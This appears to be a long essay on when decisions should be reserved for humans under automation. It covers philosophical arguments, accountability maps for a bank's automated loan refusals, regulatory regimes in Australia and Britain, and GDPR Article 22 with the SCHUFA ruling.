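Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, built the chatbot ELIZA in 1966 and was disturbed that people believed it was intelligent. In *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976), he granted that computers might reach correct decisions in courts and psychiatry, but thought they would do so on grounds that no human should accept. He concluded, in a passage quoted in Berry's *Judging Computation* (2024), that since we don't know how to make computers wise, we should not give them tasks that demand wisdom.

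In an earlier article, which Downes summarises, Weizenbaum said that scientists should reject projects with irreversible and not entirely foreseeable side effects, and gave automatic speech recognition as an example. Speech recognition is now an ordinary feature of phones, and his test would rule out almost any widely adopted technology. He made a stronger point in a remark that the blog Rough Type quotes in *Eliza's world*. Bringing computers into a complex human activity may itself be an irreversible commitment, he said, because people build so much around them. A welfare agency that lets its case workers go and loses their skills can't easily return to judging claims by hand. The option value of waiting therefore applies to the decision to automate as well as to individual cases.

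The philosopher James Moor objected that Weizenbaum had ruled out some decisions by computers on principle, when he thought evidence should settle the question. In *Are There Decisions Computers Should Never Make?*, Moor (1979) compares a computer to an outsider and argues that an outsider with the necessary information can be competent. A computer never has a bacterial infection, but it may still be good at choosing the antibiotic.

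How to test a program's competence depends on the decision. Some decisions have clear standards. A horse either wins or doesn't, so we can judge a tipster by their record alone. Others, such as a professor's grading, have fuzzy standards, so we have to look at the reasons. Moor's example was MYCIN, a program that recommended drugs for infections and could explain its recommendations. In an early evaluation, experts found 75 percent of the recommendations acceptable. If a program in a courtroom could justify its rulings as well as the best judges, Moor saw no reason in principle to reject them. His reliance on justifications has held up less well than the rest of his argument, because a language model can now write a fluent justification for almost any decision. Such a justification proves little unless someone checks that the stated reasons produced the result.

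Moor's one firm limit was that computers should never decide what our basic goals and values are, or which of them come first. He thought this would rule out very little, since people seldom change their basic goals. But a family arguing about cancer treatment has to rank two goals it already holds, long life and freedom from pain, for one particular person. If such rankings count, Moor's limit excludes more than he supposed, including much of sentencing and a good deal of medicine.

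### Whether only someone who can make amends should decide

In 2017 someone posted online a photograph of a page that he said came from a 1979 internal IBM training course. The page stated that "a computer can never be held accountable" and concluded that a computer must never make a management decision. According to Willison's *A computer can never be held accountable* (2025), a flood destroyed the original in 2019 and IBM's archivists could not find a copy, so the date rests on the owner's word. In *AI decision-making*, an article on IBM's website, Bonderud credits the line to an "IBM Training Manual, 1979" and answers "maybe" to whether AI should make management decisions.

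The conclusion follows only if whoever makes a decision must also answer for it. Organisations often separate the two, as when a minister answers to parliament for an official's mistake. Moor agreed that nobody can sue a computer, and inferred that people have a continuing duty to ask how competent the machine is, how anyone knows this, and why it should have the job instead of a person.

A person might answer for a harm that she neither chose nor foresaw. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) starts from the philosopher David Shoemaker's view that someone is answerable for a harm only if it reflects her judgement, which seems to excuse her if she couldn't have foreseen it. The paper argues that she may still have had an earlier chance to respond to the reasons against the harm, by taking precautions against harms of that type. If an AI agent leaks a confidential draft in an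 unprecedented way, the person whose role was to guard against leaks still answers for it. On the same basis, an officer could answer for an automated defence system without approving each shot. *Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare* (2026) argues that any accountability gap around AI comes from institutions' deliberate or negligent choices, not from the technology. If so, institutions can close it by choosing differently.

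Usman Zafar (2026) proposes that AI systems must never hold final authority over decisions that can cause irreversible harm, and lists death, permanent disability, indefinite loss of liberty and ecological damage from which nature can't recover. The argument rests on what Zafar calls moral reversibility capacity, the ability to bear responsibility, suffer sanctions and take part in moral repair. After an irreversible harm, someone still has to admit the wrong, accept the consequences and make what amends are possible. On this view, a system that can do none of these things should not have final authority.

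Medical ethicists use the term "moral residue" for the sense of responsibility that stays with a doctor even after a justified decision. In Undark's *Autonomous AI Agents Have an Ethics Problem* (2026), Adam Schiavi, a neurocritical care doctor, argues that an AI agent can simulate regret but cannot apologise, repair the damage or ask forgiveness. He wants a publicly named person, a "human-of-record", to authorise what each agent may do and remain answerable for it.

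The part of this argument about sanctions is open to challenge. *How to Count AIs* (2026) argues that penalties could work without fear or pain. An agent's designers and users can describe it as pursuing goals without assuming that it feels anything, and a penalty that blocks those goals might change what it does. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) suggests that AIs with property would have something to lose, so authorities could deter them as they deter companies. It also acknowledges that an agent might escape by cloning itself under new credentials, much as a dishonest business closes and reopens under another name. We already sanction companies, which have no feelings either, so the ability to suffer a penalty doesn't clearly separate people from machines.

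Amends are a better dividing line. A dead man's family wants someone to explain why it happened and apologize sincerely, and paying a fine does neither. A commander who chose the system and set its limits can give that apology, perhaps with more reason than a junior officer who had seconds to approve the strike. But whoever apologizes needs real power. *No One to Blame* (2026), which draws on interviews, reports that one source of unaccountability is naming someone as responsible who has no authority to intervene. An apology from such a person would mean little. Zafar's premise fits ordinary moral life, but it supports giving a human authority over the system more clearly than it supports putting one at the final step.

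Zafar's boundary is also too wide as stated. An implanted defibrillator decides by itself whether to shock a patient's heart, and both a wrong shock and a missed one can cause irreversible harm. If a person had to make the final decision, patients the device could have saved would die.

### Dignity and shared vulnerability

Some arguments for human decisions would hold even if the machine were always right and someone answered for it. Asaro (2012) argues in *On banning autonomous weapon systems* that states and individuals have a duty not to authorise a machine to start using lethal force on its own. Asaro also argues that human judgement is an implicit requirement of the law of war, which obliges attackers to distinguish fighters from civilians and to weigh expected civilian harm against military advantage. Christof Heyns, a former UN expert on unlawful killings, went further and called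 the use of unmanned systems to deliver force in policing an "affront to human dignity", in a passage quoted in the 2018 post *Autonomous weapon systems a threat to human dignity* on the Red Cross committee's blog.

Dignity is a hard idea to apply to autonomous weapons, because being killed by a human pilot is not obviously more dignified than being killed by a machine. Sharkey (2018), in *Autonomous weapons systems, killer robots and human dignity*, reviews the dignity argument and its critics and concludes that other weapons also offend dignity, so opponents of autonomous weapons should not rely on that argument alone.

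Susienka (2026), in *Bearing the Moral Weight*, applies the argument to courts and hospitals, where judges and doctors already owe duties to the particular person in front of them. When a judge sends someone to prison for life, Susienka thinks the defendant is owed a human being who understands what the sentence means for their life, endorses the judgement and bears its moral weight. A judge who only reads out a program's verdict doesn't provide this, even if every expert would have reached the same verdict. The defendant is then denied what Susienka calls recognition respect, the respect people are owed just for being moral agents. She also thinks that handing over decisions harms the people who do it. A judge who has to impose a harsh sentence herself, for example, has an occasion to ask whether the law should be so harsh.

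In a democratic version of this argument, the law professors Kiel Brennan-Marquez and Stephen Henderson hold that those who judge should themselves be open to judgement, so that the roles could in principle be reversed. A juror may one day be a defendant, and a doctor will one day be a patient, but a program will never stand trial or fall ill. This concern is separate from accuracy, though human institutions meet the ideal only partly. A wealthy judge is unlikely to face a charge of stealing food, and an officer at a distant base is not exposed to the strikes she approves.

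Both arguments require a good deal from the human decision-maker. A judge who spends four minutes on a case and follows a table of recommended sentences gives the defendant little recognition. Susienka admits that human sign-off on a machine's output may not be enough, since people under pressure tend to conform to it. A rule that guarantees only a signature would therefore not achieve what she argues for.

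### When reserving a decision costs lives

People make irreversible mistakes too. Suppose doctors in a region make 10,000 urgent treatment decisions a year and get 50 fatally wrong, while a program would get 30 fatally wrong. Reserving the decisions for doctors would then lead to 20 more deaths a year. Moor wrote in 1979 that if a computer's diagnoses saved many more lives, there would be a powerful moral argument for letting it decide. He also imagined computer-driven cars that crashed far less often than human drivers, except when passengers overrode them, and thought it would be better to remove the override. In the weapons debate, Reason's opinion piece *Unleashing Killer Robots Could Protect Human Rights* suggests that machines might obey the law of war and spare civilians better than soldiers do.

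Susienka's argument doesn't settle this conflict. She argues that something is lost even when the machine is as good as the expert, but doesn't say how many deaths would be too many to accept for the sake of keeping it. Twenty a year would be hard to defend. It might be reasonable to ask patients instead, and many would surely take the better odds if a doctor then sat down with them and explained the result.

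The comparison also depends on being able to count mistakes. That is possible for car crashes, where the standard is clear, but errors in many irreversible decisions are hard to detect. If a court keeps someone in prison because software predicts another crime, nobody finds out whether he would have committed it. An army that kills a suspected fighter may never learn that he was a farmer. In such cases, a claim that the machine is more accurate usually means that its output matches earlier human decisions or a stand-in for the truth, such as arrests.

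In a 2020 article, the law professor Aziz Huq found no general justification for a right to a human decision, although Susienka lists him among its supporters. He proposed a right to a well-calibrated machine decision instead. Calibration means that predictions match outcomes at the stated rate, so his proposal fits decisions with clear standards. It helps much less when people disagree about which outcome to aim for.

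Refusing to act or delaying a decision can also be irreversible. Sunstein makes this point about climate policy, where cutting emissions may mean relying more on nuclear power, which carries permanent risks of its own. A patient with sepsis can die while a doctor reviews the file. In the calculation above, waiting is no longer worthwhile once the loss from delay exceeds 40, and for that patient the loss may be total. A rule that reserves only the decision to act for people, and lets software refuse treatment or leave a call for help unanswered, ignores the irreversible harm that inaction can cause.

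### Five criteria for reserving a decision

These arguments lead to five questions to ask before reserving a decision for people. Li's examples show that the questions are separate. An automated trade worth $500 million may be irreversible but raise no dispute about values, while a researcher judging whether she has made "reasonable progress" on a grant has to apply a vague standard, though nothing irreversible is at stake.

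| Criterion | Question to ask | What the answer changes |
|---|---|---|
| Severity | How much does someone lose if the decision is wrong? | A small permanent loss needs no special rule |
| Reversibility | Can anyone restore or adequately compensate the loss, and how soon? | If so, a fast appeal may protect people better than a human first decision |
| Time available | Can a person examine the case before the delay does more harm than the check prevents? | If not, people should decide beforehand when the system may run and within what limits |
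| Contested values | Would people who agree on the facts still disagree about what to do? | If so, more data will not settle it, and people with the authority to choose must do so |
| Need for an answerable person | Does the person affected have a claim to a human who takes responsibility for the decision? | If so, that human needs the time and the power to decide otherwise |

The first two criteria are reasons to delay a decision and get better information, whether or not a person does this. Contested values and the need for someone to be answerable are the reasons to involve a person. The time available then determines at which decision point that person can be useful.

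A life sentence meets all five criteria, since a court can take months and the defendant has a strong claim to a judge who will answer for the sentence. A strike on a named person also meets them when staff have spent days planning it. When a ship defends itself against an incoming missile, there is no time to review each shot, so the decision to reserve for a person is the captain's order to switch the system on. For the van owner's loan, an appeal that a person hears within a week would probably help her more than an officer's signature on every refusal, unless she would lose the business while she waits.

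Accuracy is not on the list because it determines how much is lost by reserving a decision for people. Where the standard is clear and the machine makes fewer fatal mistakes than people, whoever reserves the decision should say how many additional deaths the rule will cause and why it is worth them. Experiments are needed to test whether human reviewers catch enough errors to reduce that number. Zafar would give people the final authority but still wants their judgement bound by structure, because unstructured decisions are inconsistent and leave no reasons that anyone can audit.

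## Methods for assigning a named person to each decision point

An accountability map records in advance who is responsible for each decision. A rule that reserves a decision for people leaves open which person must make it. If a bank requires a human to approve every refusal and one turns out to be wrong, the lending team, the software team and the scoring company can still blame one another.

Besides who decides, who answers, to whom and on what evidence, a map should show how to undo the decision, since mistakes get harder to repair with time. A team could make the map like this:

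1. Take a real case. Walk back from the result to the decision to buy the system, then forward to the last appeal, and write down every decision point along the way.
2. Find out who makes each choice in practice, by asking staff and watching them work.
3. Name the person who will explain that choice, and check that she has the power to change it.
4. Write down which forum can question her and what records it would need.
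5. Write down how to undo the decision, and how long that takes.
6. Look for rows with no name or with two, and repair them.
7. Try the map on an old complaint, and agree which events will reopen it.

### Finding the choices and the people

Teams that start from the organisation chart tend to miss choices that no department thinks of as its own. Cobbe, Lee and Singh (2021), in *Reviewable Automated Decision-Making*, start from the process instead, which they divide into commissioning, model building, decision-making and investigation. They take their method from English administrative law, under which judges review the whole course of a public body's decision, from before it is made to its effects on people. Cobbe and colleagues think companies' automated decisions need the same broad view, though they don't propose holding companies to public-sector standards.

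For the van owner's loan, commissioning covers whether to automate and which score to buy. Model building covers what the score predicts and the data behind it. Decision-making covers the steps from setting the threshold to sending the refusal letter, and investigation includes her appeal and any decision to stop using the score. Problems often start outside the model, so explaining the model is not enough. An explanation of her score of 574 might list the debts that lowered it without revealing that they were somebody else's, or that the bank had chosen 600 as its threshold.

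Many organisations assign named people to decisions with a responsibility-assignment chart, called RACI after the initials of its four roles. Tasks go down the side and people across the top. *Responsible* people do the work, the *accountable* person has the final say, *consulted* people give advice beforehand, and *informed* people are told afterwards. The usual rule is that each task has exactly one accountable person. For the loan threshold, the bank's risk analysts might be responsible, the head of lending accountable, the compliance team consulted and the loan officers informed.

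The chart is quick to make, and it is easy to spot a task with no accountable person or more than one. But "accountable" only means having the final say inside the organisation. The chart has no column for a forum that the accountable person must answer to, so the head of lending can be listed as accountable for years without anyone asking her to justify the threshold. It has no column for evidence either. Because it lists tasks, it also misses some important choices that nobody is assigned to make, such as whether to buy a score at all. And a C, for "consulted", doesn't show whether the compliance team had a month to object or got an email on the last afternoon.

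### What the bank buys from others

Most charts cover only one organisation, but the loan process involves several. Cobbe, Veale and Singh (2023), in *Understanding Accountability in Algorithmic Supply Chains*, describe systems that several companies run together, passing data between them while the service is in use. The scoring company might rent computers from a cloud provider, take payment records from a credit bureau and use another firm's model to read bank statements. Each company usually knows its own suppliers and customers but little about anyone further along the chain. Cobbe, Veale and Singh call this limit the accountability horizon. They also note that a few large providers are part of many chains, which gives those providers power over the terms.

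So the bank cannot fill in every row from its own information. Where a supplier made the choice, the map should name the person at the bank who accepted it and, if the bank can find out, the person at the supplier who made it. The person at the bank needs things that only a contract can give her, such as notice of new versions, test results for different kinds of applicant, and access to the record behind an individual score. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which supervises how financial firms treat their customers, considers it good practice for firms to have a clear view of significant changes to suppliers' models, according to Lewis Silkin's *Building AI The Right Way* (2026).

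A small bank may not be able to get such a contract, and the law firm Addleshaw Goddard thinks that detailed checks on a proprietary tool may sometimes be unrealistic. Britain's Critical Third Parties regime is a partial remedy, since it lets regulators oversee a supplier directly once the Treasury has designated it. In January 2026 the House of Commons Treasury Committee complained that the Treasury had designated no major AI or cloud provider since the regime began in 2024, and asked it to do so by the end of the year. Regulation Tomorrow's *TSC publishes regulator responses to its report on AI in financial services* (2026) reports that the Treasury replied in April that it was gathering evidence and expected to make its first decisions during 2026. Even a designation would help mainly with outages and security, and wouldn't tell the van owner why her score was 574.

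### Records that a forum can use

Naming a person is of little use to a forum if that person can't produce records. Companies sometimes withhold records to protect trade secrets. Cobbe and colleagues cite an Australian applicant who could not learn how a system had calculated rental subsidies because a third party owned the system and its intellectual property. They also describe a more ordinary cause, *unwitting opacity*, in which the people who design and run a system don't think to record organisational choices. Companies can also hide things by providing too much information, either deliberately or because they haven't considered what the forum needs.

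The remedy is to choose records according to the stage and who will read them. When it buys a score, the bank would record its reasons and the alternatives it rejected. It would ask the provider for the model's data sources, test results and version history. For each decision, it would store the score, the model version, the threshold used, what the officer saw on her screen and what she wrote. After an investigation, it should record what went wrong and what changed. An ombudsman hearing one complaint needs a page or two of these records, while a supervisor checking for discrimination needs the records of every decision.

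Raji, Smart and colleagues (2020), in *Closing the AI Accountability Gap*, designed an internal audit that gathers much of this evidence before a system launches. The auditors work for the company but not for the team that built the product, and they go through five stages:

- **Scoping:** they compare the intended use with the company's stated principles and ask whom it could harm.
- **Mapping:** they find out who built which part and who else has a stake in the product.
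- **Collecting artifacts:** they check that the documents a careful team would have written exist, such as a model card, which sets out a model's purpose and its performance for different groups.
- **Testing:** they try to make the system fail, and rank the failures by likelihood and severity, as safety engineers do.
- **Reflection:** they weigh the results against the principles and draw up a plan to fix the problems, or advise against launching.

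Missing documents can also show gaps in the map. If nobody described the training data, there is a good chance that nobody was in charge of it. The method's weakness is that the auditors are not independent of the company, which pays them and decides whether to act on their findings or show them to outsiders. In Bovens's terms, an internal audit department is a forum, but the consequences it can impose depend on the managers it examines. Raji and colleagues intended the method to complement outside audits.

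### Australia's compulsory maps

Australia has gone furthest in writing maps into law. Its Financial Accountability Regime grew out of a Royal Commission into misconduct in finance and replaced an earlier scheme for bank executives. It has applied to banks since March 2024 and to insurers and pension trustees since March 2025. The Australian Prudential Regulation Authority (APRA) and the Australian Securities and Investments Commission (ASIC) run it together, and their information paper for companies, *Financial Accountability Regime* (2026), sets out the main duties.

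Every company under the regime must identify its "accountable persons", meaning directors and the most senior executives, whose combined responsibilities must cover all areas of the business. Larger companies, such as banks with more than A$20 billion in assets, must also give the regulators an accountability map showing lines of reporting and responsibility, and a signed statement from each accountable person. They must send a new version within 30 days of a material change. Changing someone's duty from "ensure" to "oversight" is likely to count as material. This is sensible because a manager who promises only to oversee a credit score takes on much less responsibility than one who must ensure that it works.

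Companies must hold back at least 40 percent of an accountable person's variable pay for at least four years, unless the amount held back would be below A$50,000. Four years is long enough for the faults of a badly chosen credit score to appear. Companies must also cut the person's variable pay if she fails in her duties, and APRA and ASIC can disqualify her from such posts without going to court.

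APRA and ASIC's *Financial Accountability Regime* guidance on the signed statements shows how to divide responsibility for a subject without gaps or confusion. Its example is risk appetite, the amount of risk a company is willing to take. The board approves it, the chief executive may answer for keeping the company within it, the chief risk officer for monitoring and reporting, and the head of internal audit for independently reviewing the controls. All four are listed under the same heading, but each answers for a different action. People may also hold a responsibility jointly if each of them declares it in their own statement.

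Statements that cover the whole business can still leave gaps in responsibility for an automated decision. The van owner's loan falls under at least four of the topics the guidance suggests executives consider, and the suggested allocation gives risk modelling, data quality, outsourcing and dispute resolution to four different executives. A bank could satisfy the regulators with a complete set of statements and still have nobody who decides when to stop using the score, because the legal map shows people and reporting lines rather than points in a process, such as the threshold. The bank needs both a legal map and a process map, and it should check that everyone named in the process map appears in the legal one or reports to someone who does.

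### Reasonable steps in Britain

Britain's Senior Managers and Certification Regime attaches duties to named people. Each senior manager has a Statement of Responsibilities and must take "reasonable steps" to prevent regulatory breaches in her area. If she doesn't, the Financial Conduct Authority or the Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises the soundness of banks and insurers, can act against her personally. Firms also keep management responsibility maps.

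No senior manager function is designated for AI, and the FCA doesn't think one is necessary. In the Treasury Committee's *Oral evidence* (2025), the FCA's David Geale told MPs that "somebody is on the hook" for the technology. The chair suggested this meant the chief executive and the chief risk officer, and Geale replied that it could also be the head of the business unit. Addleshaw Goddard expects attention to fall on the executives in charge of operations and risk, but warns that the manager who handles credit applications could not escape responsibility by pointing to them.

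Firms know less about what they have to do. At the same hearing, Tom Mutton of the Bank of England cited a survey in which only 34 percent of managements felt they fully understood the models they used. Geale said that his supervisors would not inspect individual models and would probably not spot a rogue piece of data. They would look at what the firm had expected, what the model produced and which controls the firm had. That is a reasonable way to supervise thousands of firms, but it makes the supervisors depend on evidence that the firms themselves collect.

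In its January 2026 report, the Treasury Committee concluded that the FCA, the Bank of England and the Treasury were not doing enough about the risks of AI. It asked the FCA to publish practical guidance by the end of the year, including on how much assurance senior managers need to defend themselves when AI causes harm (Regulation Tomorrow, *House of Commons Treasury Committee report on AI in financial services*, 2026). All three bodies denied taking a "wait and see" approach and replied that existing rules already cover AI (Financial Institutions News, *Regulators reject AI "wait and see" criticism*, 2026).

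The FCA's board asked Sheldon Mills to examine how AI would change retail finance by 2030. In *The Mills Review*, Mills (2026) found that no firm wanted to change the principle of personal accountability, but many were unsure how to comply with it as they automated more. He classified uses of AI by the role left to the human and assessed how well the regime works for each.

| Human role | In the loan example | How the regime copes, according to Mills |
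|---|---|---|
| Operator | The officer uses software to add up the applicant's income | Works well |
| Collaborator | The officer and the software go through the file together | Works well |
| Consultant | The software recommends refusal, and the officer decides | Works well, but the officer may need to challenge the output |
| Approver | The software prepares the refusal, and the officer authorises it | Accountability is clear, but oversight is harder |
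| Observer | Refusals go out automatically, and the officer watches the results | Accountability is clear but harder to exercise, and control is hard to prove |

The same loan process can fit two rows of this table. The bank's policy may say that the officer decides on a recommendation, while an officer with 90 seconds for each file is approving what the software has prepared. A manager who relies on the policy will think the regime poses no difficulty for her. Most British firms are probably still in the easier rows. Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) summarises an October 2026 survey by the Bank of England and the FCA, in which 80 percent of the 105 firms that answered in full had deployed AI agents, mostly to support decisions that people make and carry out.

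Mills warns that as AI becomes more autonomous, regulators may struggle to find a responsible party, and he cites Santoni de Sio and Mecacci's work on responsibility gaps. He recommends that the FCA clarify how senior managers can show they took reasonable steps. He also suggests that the FCA use AI in its own supervision only up to the "approver" row, so that human supervisors keep the key decisions.

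The FCA published examples of good and poor practice in *AI in financial services* on 19 October 2026. The Paypers' *FCA sets out AI good and poor practice for UK firms* (2026) reports that one firm set up an independent ethics panel to review proposed uses before launch. Other firms launched AI tools first and added governance later. When problems appeared, staff had no clear way to escalate them or challenge decisions, and the late fixes left gaps in accountability, according to the National Law Review's *AI in UK Financial Services*. The FCA also warned that adding human review can falsely reassure a firm while the underlying fault remains. Senior managers don't need to be technical specialists, but they must understand the risks well enough to oversee them.

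This gives the Committee part of what it asked for. The FCA presents the examples as illustrations that create no new requirements (Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, *FCA Publishes Good And Poor Practice*, 2026), so a manager can't treat them as a list of steps that will protect her. A hypothetical case from Addleshaw Goddard shows what remains unresolved. A manager approves an AI tool that tested well, after advisers tell her that it will sometimes behave unexpectedly and that nobody can fully prevent this. Average processing time falls from a month to two days. In 95 percent of cases customers get the result they would have got anyway, but in the other 5 percent the tool fails badly. Addleshaw Goddard's lawyers think there are strong arguments that she is not personally culpable, but they call it arguable.

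A map would make the question easier by dividing it into separate decisions. Approving the tool with a known flaw is one of them, and it is defensible on these facts. Someone also had to decide how to catch the bad 5 percent, how quickly to help those customers and when to stop. If those rows of the map are empty, the manager's weak point is that she didn't fill them in before the launch, when she could have.

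### The completed loan map

Suppose the bank's first draft of its own map has two faults. The row for switching off the score is blank, because the bank's staff assumed that the provider was monitoring for errors, but the contract leaves monitoring to the bank. The row for the threshold has two names, the head of lending and the chief risk officer, who both signed the document that set it at 600. One assumed that the other's team had considered the harm to people whom the bank wrongly refuses, but that team had calculated only the bank's break-even point.

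To fill the blank row, the bank gives the chief risk officer the duty to watch for errors and the power to suspend the score. He needs a trigger, because without one he could always wait another month. Each month, staff who haven't seen the scores re-read 200 random refusals and count those that rest on a factual mistake, such as another person's record. If they find more than 10, he suspends the score. If the true rate of these mistakes is 3 percent, he will suspend the score needlessly in about 4 months out of 100. If the rate has risen to 8 percent, the first month's sample will lead to a suspension about 93 percent of the time. Re-reading can't show whether applicants refused on correct facts would have repaid, so the trigger covers only factual mistakes.

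The bank follows the Australian example and separates the actions involved in setting the threshold. The chief risk officer's team estimates the losses at each possible threshold, including losses to applicants the bank wrongly refuses. The head of lending chooses the threshold and answers for it. The duty is not joint because each party could then assume that the other had done the harder part.

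The finished map has eleven rows. A real one would give the current holder's name beside each role.

| Decision point | Decider | Person who answers | Forum | Evidence | Way to undo |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whether to automate | Board | Chief executive | Financial supervisor | Business case, with the rejected alternatives | Return to judging files without a score |
| Which score to use | Purchasing manager | Chief operating officer | Financial supervisor | Tender file, contract, review of the provider's target and data | Use the exit clause and change supplier |
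| What to optimise | Provider's lead modeller | Provider's product director | The bank, under the contract | Model card, results of the bank's own trial | Retrain with a different target |
| Which data to use | Provider's data manager | Provider's product director | Data protection authority | List of sources, tests for different groups | Remove the source and retrain |
| Where to set the threshold | Head of lending | Head of lending | Board's risk committee | Estimated losses to the bank and to applicants at each line | Move the line and re-read refusals near it |
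| What to check before scoring | Applications manager | Head of lending | Data protection authority | Log of what each applicant saw and corrected | Correct the record and score again |
| How to present the result | Software manager | Chief operating officer | Internal audit | Past versions of the screen, trials with officers | Restore the earlier screen |
| Whether to accept the recommendation | Loan officer | Head of lending, who sets the caseload | Financial ombudsman | Officer's written reason, time spent on the file | Approve the loan before the letter goes out |
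| What to send and record | Operations manager | Chief operating officer | Financial ombudsman | Copy of the letter, time of sending | Hold letters for a day, or withdraw one |
| How to hear an appeal | Appeals officer who has not seen the score | Head of complaints | Financial ombudsman, then a court | Appeal file, dates of receipt and reply | Approve within a week, compensate for lost income |
| When to switch off | Model monitoring manager | Chief risk officer | Financial supervisor | Monthly re-reading of 200 refusals | Suspend the score, with officers judging each file |

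The provider's director answers to the bank, but the van owner cannot enforce that duty, so the bank's chief operating officer must also answer for accepting the provider's target and data. The tender file must therefore include a review of both. The loan officer makes the decision, but her manager answers for it to the ombudsman because he can change her caseload and she can't. He can still discipline her if she had ample time to open the file and never did.

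The van owner needs only one address for complaints and a reply within a week. The head of complaints uses the map to find out who made the mistake.

### Drift, scapegoats and too many names

Maps go out of date as people leave, teams merge and temporary workarounds become permanent. APRA and ASIC say a statement must describe accountability as it operates in practice, and they can query a company whose statements conflict with its other documents. The 30-day rule covers changes in people's duties but may not cover a change in the software. If the provider releases a version that scores twice as many applicants below 600, it has in effect moved the bank's threshold without changing anyone's job. The FCA found that some firms had failed to adapt their monitoring as their systems changed. The bank should therefore review the map after any new version or change of staff. Twice a year, it can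 also pick an old complaint and ask each person on the map to produce the evidence listed in their row. If someone can't, that part of the map no longer matches the work.

Naming someone who lacks authority over the decision is a worse problem. If the map said that the loan officer answered for every refusal, it would officially make her a moral crumple zone. The Australian regime guards against this at the top of the organisation. An accountable person must be senior, must have actual or effective responsibility for managing or controlling her area, and is expected to help write the statement she signs. In Britain a manager is in breach only if she fell short of what was reasonable, which protects those who tried and were unlucky. But both sets of rules deal mainly with executives, and neither prevents a firm from blaming the loan officer internally. Mills judges accountability in the "observer"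 row to be clear but harder to exercise. That comes uncomfortably close to describing a scapegoat, because the regulator would know whom to call but the observer would have little control over what happened. The best check is to ask what each named person could stop today without permission. If the answer is nothing, the firm should name someone more senior.

Naming too many people can be as bad as naming no one. Mondaq's *Cultures Reshaped By Automation* observes that knowledge of an AI system is usually scattered across technology, operations, compliance and risk departments. A map that lists everyone would recreate the problem of many hands. APRA and ASIC warn that registering many less senior people may dilute accountability, but that registering only a few executives may concentrate it wrongly if they don't control all of the business. They decline to recommend a number. The loan map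 assigns one person to answer for each of its eleven decision points, six people in all, five of them at the bank. A forum hearing a complaint about one refusal would normally need to question two or three of them.

Regulators have no complete reply to the objection that naming a person for each decision point takes time, and at a small lender one person may be responsible for half of them. Australia exempts smaller companies from submitting accountability maps but encourages them to keep their own records. A lender with twenty staff could manage with a single page, as long as someone other than the person who set the threshold hears the appeals.

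## Laws that require a person to decide about individuals

A company can usually choose which steps of a decision to leave to software. For some decisions about individuals, however, the law requires a person to decide, or at least to reconsider the decision when someone complains.

### From France in 1978 to the GDPR

In 1974 *Le Monde* revealed that the French government planned to link its files on citizens through a single identification number. The outcry led to the data protection law of January 1978. The law barred courts from basing a decision that involved judging someone's behaviour on automated processing that defined the person's profile or personality. Public authorities and companies, such as banks, could use such processing, but not as the only basis for a decision of this kind. The law also gave people the right to know and contest the reasoning behind automated processing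 used against them.

In 1995 the EU's Data Protection Directive extended a version of the weaker rule to every member state. The French rule applied to decisions that judged someone's behaviour, while the directive covered decisions that had legal effects on a person or significantly affected her. The processing still had to evaluate something personal, such as her creditworthiness or her performance at work.

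The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) replaced the 1995 Data Protection Directive in May 2018. The directive's rule on automated decisions applied only if the software evaluated personal aspects of someone. Article 22 of the GDPR dropped that condition, so it can cover a decision made by applying a fixed rule to a date of birth.

### What Article 22 forbids and allows

Article 22 applies when three conditions are met:

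1. Someone makes a decision about a person.
2. The decision rests solely on automated processing.
3. It has legal effects on her or affects her in a similarly significant way. The GDPR's preamble gives the example of an online credit application that software refuses automatically.

Most disputes are about the second condition. The EU's data protection authorities warned in guidelines revised in 2018 that an organisation cannot avoid Article 22 by adding a token human reviewer. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision and must consider all the relevant data.

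The Amsterdam Court of Appeal examined such a claim in 2023, in a case brought by four drivers whose accounts Uber had deactivated after its systems flagged suspected fraud. Uber said its staff had reviewed the cases, but the court found that the company had not demonstrated meaningful human intervention for three of the drivers. As the news site Netzpolitik reports in *Workplace Data Abuses Could Soon Be Harder to Uncover* (2026), nobody had heard the drivers, and Uber had not shown that its reviewers had enough information and authority to change the outcome. Uber had to prove that the review was real, which is sensible because the drivers could not have seen it.

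A solely automated decision is still lawful if it is necessary for a contract with the person, if national or EU law authorises it, or if the person has given explicit consent. In the contract and consent cases, the organisation must let the person give their point of view, contest the decision and have a human step in. A law that authorises such decisions must contain its own safeguards. Stricter conditions apply to sensitive data, such as data about health or religion.

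Article 22 therefore rarely reserves a decision entirely for a person. If an exception applies, a bank can refuse loans automatically and involve a human only when a customer asks for one. The GDPR gives the bank a month to respond to such a request, and up to three months in complex cases. By then, the bank may no longer be able to undo a mistake and may only be able to compensate the van owner.

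### The SCHUFA ruling

Article 22 was harder to apply when one company calculated a score and another, such as a lender, used it. The scoring company could say it had decided nothing, and the lender could say its own staff had decided. The Court of Justice of the EU addressed this problem in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, Germany's main credit agency (C-634/21).

A lender had refused a loan to an applicant, identified as OQ, after receiving a poor SCHUFA score. OQ asked SCHUFA for the data behind the score. SCHUFA outlined how it calculated scores but called the factors and their weights a trade secret. It also argued that the lenders made the decisions. The German court hearing the case had found that a poor score almost always led lenders to refuse consumer loans.

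The Court of Justice ruled that calculating a score is itself an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to make, perform or end a contract. Otherwise the agency would not have owed people Article 22 rights, and the lender, which would have owed them those rights, would not have had the information they needed. The Court also confirmed that Article 22 is a prohibition in principle, so it protects people who never invoke it, including those who can't object because they don't know that software refused them. The Court left the German court to check whether Germany's law on credit scoring counted as a law authorising such decisions.

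### SCHUFA and the refused loan

Suppose the bank's officers confirm 97 of every 100 refusals the software marks. The bank is drawing strongly on the score, so the scoring company made an Article 22 decision about the van owner when it gave her a score of 574. If the officers confirm refusals without assessing the applications themselves, the bank has made one too.

Each company needs an exception. The bank can argue that automated refusal is necessary for her loan contract, but that is hard to maintain when officers used to read the files themselves. The scoring company has no contract with her. It might argue that the score is necessary for her contract with the bank, because the exception mentions a contract with "a" data controller (an organisation that decides how to use the data), but this argument has the same weakness. Without an exception, the scoring company may not produce scores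 for this use.

If an exception applies, the van owner can ask for a person to step in at the scoring company as well as at the bank. This helps her a lot, because the mistake is in the company's records. A loan officer who reconsidered her case using the same score would still be relying on the wrong debts.

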